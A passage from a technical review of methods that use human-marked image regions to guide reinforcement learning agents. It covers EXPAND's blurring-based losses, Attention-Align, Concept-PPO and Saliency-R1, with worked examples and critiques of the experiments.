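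Blurring the unmarked regions was a compromise. Guan and colleagues write in the workshop version that the alteration would ideally act on whole objects, for example by moving the other passengers in a taxi game or changing the background colour in Pong, but that this can be very difficult even in simulated environments. Blurring the billboard only weakens its link to the sign, while moving it away would break the link completely.

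### Two uses for each copy

The network learns from the blurred copies in two ways. First, each copy keeps the judgement given to the original image. If "right" was good in the original, it is still good when the bird is blurred, so the program also computes the advantage loss on each copy and averages the results. One judgement therefore labels six images, the original and its five copies.

The copies also serve for the invariance loss, which compares the Q-values of every action before and after the blur:

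$$L_I = \frac{1}{g} \sum_{i=1}^{g} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a} \left| Q(s,a) - Q(\tilde{s}_i, a) \right|.$$

Here $\tilde{s}_i$ is the $i$-th copy, $g$ is the number of copies and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This loss uses only the trainer's boxes, not the "good" or "bad" feedback, and it covers actions that nobody has judged.

Suppose the trainer boxes the apple and the basket. In one copy, the bird is blurred, and the Q-values are 0.80 for "left", 0.95 for "stay" and 0.70 for "right". The agent would now stay instead of going left, so its preference for "left" depended on the bird.

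| | Left | Stay | Right | Loss if "right" is good | Loss if "left" is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Blurred copy | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |

If "right" is good, the loss on the copy is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, because "stay" now has the highest Q-value. If "left" is bad, the loss on the copy is 0, because "left" has already dropped below "stay" there. The invariance loss is 0.083 for either judgement, which is the average of the three differences in Q-value between the original and the copy (0.20, 0.05 and 0).

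The advantage loss has a weight of 1.0 on the original and on the copies, and the invariance loss has a weight of 0.1. With one copy, the total loss for "right is good" is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.083, or about 0.558, and the total for "left is bad" is 0.158.

To see how the losses work together, suppose training can change each of the six Q-values independently and takes one gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the total loss for "right is good". On the original, "left" falls to 0.897, "stay" rises slightly to 0.903 and "right" rises to 0.80. On the copy, "left" rises slightly to 0.803, "stay" falls to 0.847 and "right" rises to 0.80. The advantage losses shrink to about 0.10 and 0.05, and the invariance loss falls from 0.083 to 0.05. In a real network, all six values depend on the same weights, so the changes would not follow this pattern exactly.

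Nearly all of this movement comes from the advantage loss, which uses the trainer's judgement. With three actions and one copy, the invariance loss moves a Q-value only a thirtieth as far. It also pulls the Q-values on the original and the copy toward each other, even when that moves one of them in the wrong direction. Suppose the trainer judged "left" to be bad, and its Q-value is higher on the original than on the copy. The invariance loss would lower it on the original, as it should, but would also raise it on the copy. If "left" became the highest-valued action on the copy again, the advantage loss would push it back down.

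The low weight guards against a trivial solution. Guan and colleagues note that a network could bring the invariance loss to zero by giving every action the same Q-value in every state. Such a network could not tell a good action from a bad one. "Good" judgements would not correct it, because every action would tie for the highest Q-value and have an advantage of 0. Only "bad" judgements and the environment's rewards would make the Q-values differ again.

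The two 2020 versions of the paper describe the invariance loss as a mean squared error, while the NeurIPS version uses the unsquared difference. Squaring would reduce the example's 0.083 to 0.014. It would also weaken the correction as the difference shrank, whereas the unsquared loss corrects small differences as strongly as large ones.

### Content and style

The idea behind the method comes from a causal account of how images arise. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, assume that two hidden factors, content and style, produce an image. Only content affects the answer to the task, and style varies independently of it. For telling dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animal are content, while the background, the lighting and the camera lens are style. If $C$ is the content, $S$ the style and $Y$ the answer, then setting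 the style to any two values $s_i$ and $s_j$ leaves the relation between content and answer unchanged:

$$p^{do(S=s_i)}(Y \mid C) = p^{do(S=s_j)}(Y \mid C).$$

The notation $do(S=s_i)$ means that someone sets the style to $s_i$, as in an experiment, rather than finding an image that already has that style. Nobody can directly set the style of an existing photograph, so Mitrovic and colleagues imitate such interventions by rotating, cropping and recolouring images, and train their network to give the same predictions for every version of an image.

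*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that deciding which changes leave the content alone takes domain knowledge from a practitioner, who normally chooses one set of transformations for a whole dataset. In EXPAND, the trainer decides for each frame by drawing boxes. Whatever is inside them counts as content, and the rest is style. The bird can be style in one frame and content in another, for instance one where it is about to snatch the apple.

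The assumption that style is independent of content fits poorly with the method's purpose. Marks are most useful when the two are correlated, for example when the bird always flies above the apple. If the bird's position had nothing to do with the apple's, the agent could gain nothing by watching the bird, and there would be no lasting shortcut to unlearn. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) drops the assumption and allows content to influence style, though not the reverse. This matches the example better, and augmentation can still count as a change of style alone.

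Mitrovic and colleagues also observe that choosing a set of augmentations implicitly defines what counts as style. EXPAND's augmentation is blurring, so the network learns only that the billboard's sharpness is irrelevant, even if the trainer means that everything about the billboard is. If the trainer forgets to box the apple, the same losses teach the network to ignore the apple's details.

The invariance loss also raises a difficulty specific to reinforcement learning. The trainer marks what matters for judging an action, and Guan and colleagues start from the intuition that small changes elsewhere should not alter the agent's policy. But the loss is stricter and penalizes changes in the Q-values themselves. Q-values estimate all future reward, and something in an unmarked region can affect that total without affecting which action is best now.

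Suppose the basket game has a small timer in the corner. With little time left, the agent can catch fewer apples, so all three Q-values should be lower, but the best move for this apple is the same. A trainer explaining why "right" was good would have no reason to box the timer. If blurring it changed the Q-values from 1.00, 0.90 and 0.70 to 1.50, 1.40 and 1.20, the agent's ranking of the moves and its advantage loss of 0.30 would stay the same. The invariance loss would be 0.50, six times as large as in the bird example, even though the agent was right to take the timer into account. Meanwhile, the ordinary Q-learning update would be training the network to use the timer, because the timer helps predict the reward.

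## EXPAND's results with simulated trainers

To test whether the boxes help, Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with DQN-Feedback, which is EXPAND without the boxes. DQN-Feedback receives the same judgements, and it learns from rewards and from the advantage loss on the original images. They also compared EXPAND with DQN-TAMER, but DQN-TAMER learns from judgements through a separate model, so EXPAND could beat it even if the boxes didn't help.

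### Five tasks and a program for a trainer

The 2021 paper covers five tasks, with five runs per method from different random seeds. A program gave all the feedback in these experiments, using trained agents for the "good" and "bad" judgements and hand-written rules for the boxes.

| Task | Goal | What the rules marked |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi | Pick up the right passenger and drive to the destination | The taxi, the passenger and the destination |
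| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent | The ball and both paddles |
| Asterix | Collect targets and avoid enemies | The closest targets and the enemies in nearby lanes |
| Enduro | Overtake as many cars as possible in 1,000 steps | The lanes, the player's car and the cars in front of it |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Solve the first room within 1,000 steps | A selection from the agent, monster, key, platforms and ladders, depending on the agent's location |

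Guan and colleagues added the 1,000-step limits because Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge can otherwise go on forever, which would make human training impractical. They also designed Pixel-Taxi, in which a taxi moves around a grid containing several passengers, shown as coloured dots, and earns a reward only when it drops the correct one at the destination. The passengers change places at the start of every episode, so the agent can't just memorise where to go.

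Boxes should be especially useful in Pixel-Taxi, because they single out one passenger among several similar dots. There is much less to ignore in Pong, where the area outside the boxes contains only a plain background, two border lines and the score.

For Pong, Guan and colleagues took the judgements from a ready-made agent in the Atari Zoo, a public collection of trained models. For Pixel-Taxi, they used a DQN they had trained themselves. They chose programs so that they could run many experiments with the same standard of feedback in each. One EXPAND run in Pixel-Taxi used about 30,000 judgements with boxes, which would take a person seven and a half hours at the rate they report for human trainers, 2,000 per half hour. Simulated trainers are still normal in this kind of research. *CueLearner* (2025), a method for learning from another kind of human feedback, also used them because people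 would have been impractical for so many runs, and used a real person only for a final navigation experiment.

### How many steps the boxes saved

Guan and colleagues report that EXPAND needed about 35% fewer samples than the agents without boxes in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. In Enduro it needed 80,000 steps, a third fewer than DQN-TAMER's 120,000. Because the Enduro comparison is with DQN-TAMER, the boxes may account for only part of that reduction.

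In Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND did no better than DQN-Feedback. The feedback came from rules, so a tired annotator's mistakes can't explain this. A more likely reason is that rewards in this game are rare and the agent needs a long sequence of moves to get one. In a longer 2020 version of the paper, a DQN without feedback didn't solve the room once in 100,000 steps. Judgements can guide an agent through the room one move at a time, and knowing which objects matter may add little. In the same 2020 version, where people trained the agents on this game, EXPAND solved the room twice as often as DQN-TAMER. Given the later tie with DQN-Feedback, that lead may have come from how EXPAND learns from judgements rather than from its boxes.

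The workshop paper by Guan and colleagues has the most useful figures for separating these effects, because it includes the same agent without boxes as well as DQN-TAMER. The figures show how much each agent used before reaching about the same level of play in Pixel-Taxi or Pong.

| Task | Agent | Environment steps | Judgements | Judgements per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi | EXPAND | 130,000 | about 30,000 | about 23 |
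| Pixel-Taxi | Same agent without boxes | 170,000 | over 40,000 | about 24 |
| Pixel-Taxi | DQN-TAMER | 180,000 | over 40,000 | about 22 |
| Pong | EXPAND | 150,000 | under 40,000 | up to 27 |
| Pong | Same agent without boxes | over 250,000 | over 60,000 | about 24 |
| Pong | DQN-TAMER | 230,000 | over 55,000 | about 24 |

EXPAND needed 24% fewer steps than the same agent without boxes in Pixel-Taxi and at least 40% fewer in Pong. The larger reduction in Pong is odd, because Pong has less irrelevant detail for the agent to ignore.

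The finding that EXPAND learned faster in both tasks seems solid, but I am less sure of these exact percentages. In the longer 2020 version, EXPAND again needed 130,000 steps in Pixel-Taxi, but DQN-TAMER needed over 200,000, up from 180,000, which raised EXPAND's saving from 28% to 35%. The figures also depend on which point on a learning curve counts as near-optimal, and with only five runs per method, one slow run can shift the average curve considerably.

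### Why the saving in judgements is not a separate result

Slides by Guan and colleagues report a 35% reduction in both environment samples and feedback samples. The second reduction follows from the first because the program collects feedback on every fourth episode and a simulated trainer can judge every step of those episodes, so the number of judgements stays close to a quarter of the number of steps. The last column of the table shows this for all three agents. Any change that made an agent learn in fewer steps, such as a better optimiser, would have cut the judgements by about the same proportion.

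A direct test of feedback sample efficiency would give each agent the same limited number of judgements, say 5,000, and compare their scores after equally long training. It could also vary how often the program requests feedback. In the longer 2020 version, Guan and colleagues set no limit on the simulated trainer's feedback in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. They acknowledge that actively choosing when to request feedback might be better, but they aimed to show what explanations add to judgements.

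In Pixel-Taxi, EXPAND used about 30,000 judgements, each with boxes, while the agent without boxes used just over 40,000. If adding boxes makes a judgement take more than about a third longer, a trainer saves no time. The experiment didn't measure how long people take to draw boxes, because a program drew them.

### Which use of the blurred copies helped

Guan and colleagues ran an ablation in Pixel-Taxi and Pong, testing the repeated judgements on the blurred copies and the invariance loss separately to see what each contributed. With either one, the agent learned significantly faster than with only the advantage loss on the original images, and the two together worked best. All the variants eventually reached near-optimal scores, so the copies sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

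Because the copies carry as much weight as the original image in the advantage loss, a judgement counts about twice as much in EXPAND as in DQN-Feedback. In Pong the copies look almost the same as the original, because blurring a plain background changes nothing. Part of EXPAND's lead there could therefore come from the extra weight on the trainer's judgements, which DQN-Feedback could match by doubling the weight of its advantage loss.

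The ablation partly answers this objection. The variant with only the invariance loss gives the judgements their normal weight, and it still learned faster than the agent without boxes. This is a little surprising, given the low weight of the invariance loss. The reason may be that this loss can keep reducing the network's reliance on the unmarked regions after the advantage loss has dropped to zero.

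Guan and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 12 blurred copies per judged state, again in Pixel-Taxi and Pong, and found that having more helped only slightly. They settled on five. For a batch of 64 judgements, the network processes 128 images with one copy each, 384 with five and 832 with twelve, so a single copy would get most of the benefit with a third of the images that five require. The small gains also suggest that the benefit doesn't come from the amount of extra data, since one pair of images, sharp and blurred, already shows the network which parts of the scene it may ignore.

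### Blurring and cropping that ignore the boxes

Extra training images can help a network even if nobody has marked them, so Guan and colleagues also tested two alterations that ignore the boxes. One blurs the whole frame with a 23-pixel-wide filter and a $\sigma$ drawn at random between 2 and 10. The other, random cropping, adds a 4-pixel border around the 84 by 84 image and cuts a new 84 by 84 image from the result, which shifts the scene by up to four pixels in any direction. Neither helped, and in some tasks they made learning worse.

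The failure of the whole-frame blur is good evidence that the agent needs to see the important objects clearly, but this control is rather easy to beat because the blur nearly erases small objects. Pong's ball is a pixel or two wide at this resolution, and a single bright pixel keeps about 4% of its contrast when $\sigma$ is 2 and 0.3% when $\sigma$ is 10. The network then has to learn that "up" is the right move from an image in which the ball is barely visible. Guan and colleagues also tried a fixed set of filters in place of random ones and found no significant difference, but a fixed blur over the whole frame also hides the ball.

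A stricter control would use boxes of the same size in the wrong places, or boxes from another frame. If EXPAND still did better, its advantage would have to come from where the boxes are, not just from keeping part of the image sharp.

Random cropping is a fairer comparison, since it leaves every object visible and in the same position relative to the others. But Guan and colleagues applied it only to states that had received feedback, about a quarter of the agent's experience, so their result doesn't show that cropping is useless when applied to all of it.

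### What perfectly consistent boxes can show

If EXPAND had failed in every task even with a program that never omits an object, there would have been little reason to test it with people. Its success in Pixel-Taxi and Pong shows that its losses can speed up learning when the boxes are correct, but not how many boxes can be missing or misplaced before the benefit disappears. Both Guan and colleagues' study with three human trainers and later experiments with deliberate errors provide some evidence on this.

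The boxes in these experiments also explain less than the name "explanation" suggests. In Pong the rules mark the same three objects in every frame, whether the agent's move was good or bad, so the boxes don't show why a particular move was wrong. A person could give the same information by listing the important objects once, before training starts, if a detector then found them in each frame. In Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge, what the rules mark depends on the agent's position, but not on whether its move was judged good or bad.

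The simulated judgements also fit EXPAND unusually well. A trained agent judges every move by the same standard throughout training, as EXPAND assumes, but the participants in the virtual-dog experiment did not. People may also have a different idea of good play from a trained agent's. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) describes a method in which the trainer supplies better actions instead of verdicts. In Pong, the scripted trainer preferred to catch the ball with the corner of the paddle, while an agent trained on 500 labels from real people used a larger part of it. That agent scored 7.83. Simply imitating the same labels gave −11.26, which the paper attributes to the small number of labels and to people's suboptimal choices. To stand in for a person, a simulated trainer would have to reproduce such preferences, not just add random mistakes.

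### Related tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of EXPAND's experiments. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2023) names EXPAND as one of two closely related earlier methods, because both try to create extra task-relevant data. Its own method is for non-visual tasks, which have no image to draw boxes on, so its results don't show whether EXPAND's boxes work.

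The closest recent test is in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025), a later version of the work on combined gaze positions in Atari games. Krauss and Yairi trained a network to find the parts of a scene that predict a human player's next action. During training, they filled the parts the network left out with features from another randomly chosen frame, so the network had to keep whatever the prediction depended on. They then used the resulting maps to mask what a reinforcement learning agent sees.

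The masked agents learned slightly better and more steadily overall than agents without masks. They did better in Enduro, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man and slightly worse in Seaquest and Riverraid. This supports the idea that human information about relevance can help an agent, though the gains were smaller than EXPAND's and there were some losses. Unlike EXPAND's agents, these agents received no "good" or "bad" judgements, and the masks hid parts of the scene instead of training the network to ignore them. Krauss and Yairi had also switched off score displays beforehand, which removed one of the few distractions that boxes could have excluded in a game like Pong.

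In their comparison of two sources of human information, agents with maps inferred from players' actions significantly outperformed agents with maps based on players' gaze, even though both kinds of map came from the same people playing the same games. An agent's gains can therefore depend on the method used to find out what matters to a person. EXPAND's experiment doesn't test the effect of that choice, because it uses hand-written rules instead.

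## Penalising an agent whose attention differs from the human marks

An attention alignment loss acts directly on the network's attention, whereas EXPAND changes it indirectly by altering the image. The program computes a model saliency map for a marked image, measures how far the map is from the person's boxes, and adds that distance to the training loss. The idea, like Ross and colleagues' penalty, comes from image classification. In reinforcement learning, the results so far conflict. When Guan and colleagues tried an alignment loss as an alternative to EXPAND, the agent failed in every task, but a later method with a similar loss outscored a standard agent in five of six Atari games.

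### The loss on a four-pixel image

Let $m_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ is inside one of the trainer's boxes and 0 otherwise, and let $e_i$ be the pixel's value in the model saliency map. For an image of $N$ pixels, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (m_i - e_i)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is whatever loss the agent already learns from and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the basket game has only four pixels, and the trainer boxes the apple and the basket.

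| Pixel | Human mask | Saliency map | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Basket | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Bird | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The mean of the squared differences is 0.405. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty adds about 0.04 to the loss. Training can reduce the penalty mainly by lowering the bird's saliency and raising the basket's, because those two values are furthest from the mask.

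About half of this penalty comes from the apple and the basket, which the trainer marked. Ross and colleagues' penalty and EXPAND's invariance loss only discourage the network from using unmarked regions, and don't constrain how it weighs the marked ones. Mean squared error is stricter, because it is zero only if every marked pixel has a saliency of exactly 1. But a trainer who boxes the basket probably doesn't mean that it matters exactly as much as the apple, or that the sky in the corner of the box matters at all.

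The penalty also depends on the scale of the map. If every saliency value doubles, the bird still has half of the total, but the mean squared difference rises from 0.405 to 0.92. A map with no fixed scale can therefore get a large penalty even if its bright spots are in the right places.

Training by gradient descent requires a differentiable map, so that the program can work out how a small change in each weight would change the map. The program must also recompute the map at every update. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues would be slow here, since it runs the network once for every spot it blurs. A gradient map needs an extra backward pass, and training on it means differentiating a derivative. Building the map into the network takes less computation, because the network then outputs the map along with the Q-values.

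### Attention-Align and its coarse map

Guan and colleagues used this option for their comparison method, Attention-Align, which includes the Free Lunch Saliency module. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) introduced the module to show what an agent attends to without lowering its score. The convolutional layers of a standard Atari network reduce the image to a grid of cells, each with a list of features. The module computes one positive number for each cell and multiplies the cell's features by it. A number near zero hides that part of the image from the later layers. To draw the saliency map, the program assigns each cell's number to the area of the image that the cell covers, and adds the numbers where areas overlap.

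Attention-Align trains the network jointly on the environment's reward, the "good" and "bad" judgements and the alignment loss. Guan and colleagues set the weight of the alignment loss to 0.1, following earlier work in supervised learning. They tested the method with the same simulated trainer as EXPAND, so the boxes contained no human error. Attention-Align didn't learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

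They suggest that the failure may have occurred because predicting the boxes conflicts with seeking reward, but they report no experiment that tests this. They also take the failure as a sign that such losses might not suit deep reinforcement learning.

### Did the objectives conflict?

An alignment loss conflicts with the task reward if the agent needs to attend to something that the trainer left unmarked. Nikulin and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine with a limited oxygen supply. As the oxygen ran low, one agent's attention moved to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen, and the submarine rose to refill. If a trainer had marked only the submarine and its enemies, an alignment loss would have penalised this sensible shift of attention.

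But Attention-Align also failed in Pong, where there can be little such conflict because the boxes contain almost everything that decides the next point. EXPAND's invariance loss also restricts the use of unmarked regions, with the same boxes and the same weight of 0.1, yet EXPAND learned faster than the agent trained without boxes. So neither the boxes nor the restriction can explain the failure by itself.

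The losses could also interfere during training even if one policy would satisfy both. They change the same convolutional layers, so an update that improves the map may damage features that the Q-values depend on. One could test for this by checking whether the two losses tend to push the weights in opposite directions, or by preventing the alignment loss from changing the convolutional layers. Guan and colleagues report neither test.

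Nikulin and colleagues' comparison with human gaze offers some indirect support for a conflict. They measured how well their agents' maps predicted where people looked in five games, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The module version that kept the standard convolutional layers scored between 0.45 and 0.53 in four games and 0.66 in Space Invaders, although its agents played about as well as ordinary ones. An agent can evidently play well even when its map predicts human gaze at about chance level, so an alignment loss may have to change the map a great deal. However, gaze differs from deliberate marks, and the maps were very coarse.

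This coarseness may itself be a problem, because the map can't show a small object sharply. With the layer sizes that Guan and colleagues list, an image of 84 by 84 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers a square of 36 by 36 pixels, 18% of the image, and neighbouring squares start only 8 pixels apart. Suppose the only box is 6 by 6 pixels, around Pong's ball, and one square covers it. The squared error is smallest when the square's value is 36/1,296, or about 0.03. Combining several squares improves the fit only slightly, because the values can't be negative, so they can't cancel out around the ball. Minimising the alignment loss would thus make the map nearly blank, and because the map's values also multiply the features, the later layers would receive hardly any signal.

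The scale of the map makes this worse. When the module's weights are all zero, every cell is about 0.69. Up to 25 squares overlap near the middle of the image, so the map reaches about 17 there, while the mask is never above 1. The mean squared error against a mostly empty mask would be around 55. Multiplied by 0.1, the penalty would still be more than ten times the advantage loss of 0.30 in the basket example. Guan and colleagues don't mention rescaling the map. If they used it as Nikulin and colleagues define it, the alignment loss probably dominated early training.

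When Nikulin and colleagues divided the 49 attention values by their sum, which makes them average 0.02, the score fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest, but hardly changed in Breakout. Small values therefore lower scores in some games without preventing learning. However, those agents trained for 50 million steps, which gave the later layers plenty of time to compensate, whereas EXPAND's agents reached good scores within 150,000 steps in Pixel-Taxi, Pong and Enduro. The coarseness of the attention map also explains less in Enduro, where the boxes cover whole lanes and large squares could fit them reasonably well.

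Guan and colleagues left several other explanations open:

- They report only one weight. A weight of 0.01 might have worked, particularly if the map's scale was the problem.
- They describe no schedule for the penalty. It could have started after the network had learned some useful features, or faded out as the human term does in DQN-TAMER.
- They report no agent with the attention module but without the alignment loss. Nikulin and colleagues tested the module only with a different learning algorithm, so the module itself might have caused trouble in a deep Q-network.

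The last gap is the most serious, because without that control we can't be certain that the alignment loss caused the failure. The method failed in all five tasks, including easy ones, so I suspect a problem of scale or architecture more than a subtle disagreement between boxes and rewards.

### Concept-PPO: alignment with a network designed for it

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, had more success with a method called Concept-PPO. Their main aim was an agent whose explanations make sense to people, and they hoped to achieve it without lowering the agent's score. The method builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm with two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward to help train the actor. Concept-PPO replaces the actor with a network that works in four steps:

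1. A vision encoder divides the frame into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. For example, a frame of 210 by 160 pixels could become 336 patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with 128 numbers for each.
2. A masking module computes an attention value for every patch and multiplies the patch's features by it, which suppresses irrelevant patches.
3. A second module matches the remaining patches to concepts that people have named in advance, such as "player" or "alien".
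4. The network averages the results over all patches to get the probabilities of the actions.

The attention targets come indirectly from people. Annotators label the relevant patches and their concepts in what Ji and colleagues call "a few annotated game frames". A separate network, the attention guider, learns from these frames and then produces a target for every frame the agent sees, so people don't have to label thousands of nearly identical images. The paper doesn't state how many frames the annotators labelled, so readers can't tell from its results how much human effort the method needs. Nobody judges the agent's actions, so the labels, like Liang and colleagues' clicks, don't explain a judgement.

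The explanation loss has one term for the mask and one for the concepts:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \lVert m - m_{\text{guide}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert A - A_{\text{guide}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $m$ lists the attention value of each patch, $A$ is a table that links patches to concepts, and the guider supplies the two targets. The concept term counts only patches that the mask keeps. The total loss is $L_{\text{RL}} + \psi L_{\text{expl}}$, the same form as Attention-Align's. The paper doesn't report the value of $\psi$.

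The mask's attention values are averages of softmax outputs, so they always add up to 1 over the whole frame, but the target is 1 for every relevant patch. With ten relevant patches, the closest the mask can get is 0.1 on each. The loss then can't reach zero, but it is smallest when the relevant patches share the attention equally and the others get none. Unlike Attention-Align's map, this mask can't become blank or far too bright.

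Ji and colleagues compared Concept-PPO with ordinary PPO after five million steps of training. The scores are averages over five test episodes.

| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.2 | −2% |
| Seaquest | 438 | 770 | +76% |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 | 1,232 | +18% |
| Enduro | 218 | 336 | +54% |
| Assault | 2,852 | 3,415 | +20% |
| BattleZone | 17,000 | 28,200 | +66% |

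They report an average improvement of 20% in the last five games, but their own scores give an average of about 47%. They attribute the lack of improvement in Pong to its simple graphics. A simpler explanation is that ordinary PPO already scored close to Pong's maximum of 21.

These scores show that an agent can learn under an alignment loss, but not that the loss improved its performance. Ordinary PPO used a plain convolutional network, while Concept-PPO used a larger network with two attention modules. Ji and colleagues report no run of the new network with $\psi$ set to zero, so the architecture could account for some or all of the improvement. The paper also doesn't state how many times they trained each agent, and five episodes from one training run would reveal little about how much scores vary between runs.

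The agents were also far from playing well. Nikulin and colleagues' ordinary PPO agents scored 3,808 in Enduro and 1,920 in Seaquest after 50 million steps. Set-ups differ between papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Concept-PPO's advantage is in early learning and that its final policies might be no better.

### What the user study measured

Ji and colleagues also asked 30 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific to watch videos of agents' explanations in Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. They compared Concept-PPO with a gradient map, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and an agent with four attention maps of its own. Participants first named the objects they thought most important, then the objects each agent seemed to focus on. For each question, the researchers listed the objects that more than half of the participants had chosen. They then scored each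 method by dividing the number of objects on both lists by the number on at least one.

Concept-PPO scored 1 in Pong and Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone. According to the published percentages, the gradient map also scored 1 in Pong, so the alignment loss made a difference on this measure only in the two busier games. More than 70% of participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% in BattleZone.

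The study's design favoured Concept-PPO, though. Participants saw a list of the objects it was trained to focus on before they answered the question about its focus. The instructions for the preference question also called for explanations that link regions to named concepts, which the gradient and blurring maps don't do.

The shortfall in BattleZone is more informative because the agent seems to have learned the annotators' priorities, including an omission. The annotators had not marked the crosshair as a critical object, although 75% of participants considered it important. Only 20% thought the trained agent focused on it. The study shows that the loss makes an agent's displayed attention resemble the labels, but it doesn't test whether the agent's decisions depend on the highlighted objects.

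### Why the two results might differ

Both papers used Pong and Enduro, so the choice of games can't explain why one method failed and the other worked. Label quality can't explain it either, because Attention-Align used consistent boxes generated by a program, while Concept-PPO relied on a network's guesses.

| | Attention-Align | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Deep Q-learning | PPO |
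| Frames with a target | Those the simulated trainer judged | All |
| Smallest area of attention | 36 by 36 pixels in an 84 by 84 image | One patch, for example 10 by 10 pixels in a 210 by 160 image |
| Scale of the attention values | No upper limit | Sum fixed at 1 |
| Compared with | Agents with the same judgements | Ordinary PPO without labels |

The finer patches and the fixed scale seem the most likely causes, because they remove the two problems that the map's geometry suggests for Attention-Align. A 10 by 10 pixel patch can cover a ball without covering a fifth of the screen, and with a fixed scale, dimming the whole map can't lower the loss.

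The learning algorithm may matter too. A Q-network may need unmarked features, such as the basket game's timer, to estimate future reward. In Concept-PPO, the mask is part of the actor, so the critic can still use the timer if it processes the frame separately. Ji and colleagues don't specify how much of the network the actor and critic share.

Having a target for every frame probably helps as well. Attention-Align has targets only for judged frames, and none before the first replay. The guider provides targets for all frames from the first step, although its errors then affect every frame.

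A fair test would train each network with each algorithm, with and without the alignment loss, for the same number of steps. The number of steps matters because five million is more than thirty times what EXPAND needed in Pong. Until someone runs such a test, Concept-PPO is a good reason to doubt Guan and colleagues' general conclusion about alignment losses, but weak evidence that such losses improve play.

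### Saliency-R1: alignment as a reward

Alignment can also be part of the training reward. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write out their reasoning and an answer. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples eight responses to each question and gives each a reward. It then makes responses with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

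A response earns 1 for a correct answer, 1 for following the required format, and up to 1 for the share of its saliency inside a box around the relevant part of the image:

$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} e_i}{\sum_{i} e_i}.$$

In the four-pixel example, the apple and the basket have 0.8 of a total saliency of 1.8, so the reward would be 0.44. Doubling every saliency value leaves the reward unchanged, which avoids the problem of scale. This reward is also more lenient than mean squared error. If all the saliency were on the apple, the reward would be the maximum of 1, even though the agent ignored the basket.

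The program only needs one number per response, so it doesn't have to differentiate the map. It adds up how much each part of the image contributes directly to the words of the response, by way of the written reasoning, using values the model has already computed. Training favours responses that come with a well-placed map, but never adjusts the map itself.

This also limits conflict between the objectives. Among responses in the right format, a wrong answer earns at most 2 and a correct one at least 2, so good saliency can't make a wrong answer outscore a correct one. If all eight answers are correct, the saliency reward still distinguishes them, while the other two rewards don't. Attention-Align's loss didn't rank its objectives this way, so a better map could make up for worse Q-values.

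Gong and colleagues describe the boxes as human-annotated, which is only partly true. The boxes come from a dataset that Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, assembled from twelve earlier ones. For about 115,000 of its 438,000 examples, which ask about documents, text and charts, text-recognition software found the words that matched the answer and drew the box around them. Most of the other boxes came from the earlier datasets as outlines of objects, and for some images GPT-4 wrote the questions to go with them. According to its supplement, *Saliency-R1* uses 8,080 training examples in the same proportions as the full dataset, so software drew the boxes for roughly 2,100 of them. Few of these boxes were drawn by a person to show what a judgement rests on, and none concern the model's own responses.

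The larger of the two models, with seven billion parameters, scored 1.5% higher on average over nine benchmarks when trained with the saliency reward than without it. This is a better measure of the reward's effect than the larger gains over the original model, which also include the effect of supervised training on about 273,000 examples. On average, 19% of the original model's saliency was inside the boxes, compared with 25% after training without the saliency reward and 30% with it. The boxes in Shao and colleagues' dataset cover 13% of the image on average, so an even map would have about 13% of its saliency inside them.

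A version trained on the saliency reward alone came within 0.6% of the full method. It therefore did slightly better than the version rewarded for correct answers and format, even though it got no feedback at this stage on whether its answers were right. This is less surprising for the text and chart questions, because the box surrounds the words of the answer, so a model that finds the box has mostly found the answer. A box around Pong's ball helps much less, since the agent still has to learn which way to move.

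Gong and colleagues also started from models that could already recognise objects and read text, whereas Attention-Align had to learn to see, play and match the boxes at once. They didn't try a differentiable alignment loss on the same models, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from using alignment as a reward and how much from starting with a capable model.

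## Predicting the marks and giving them to the agent as input

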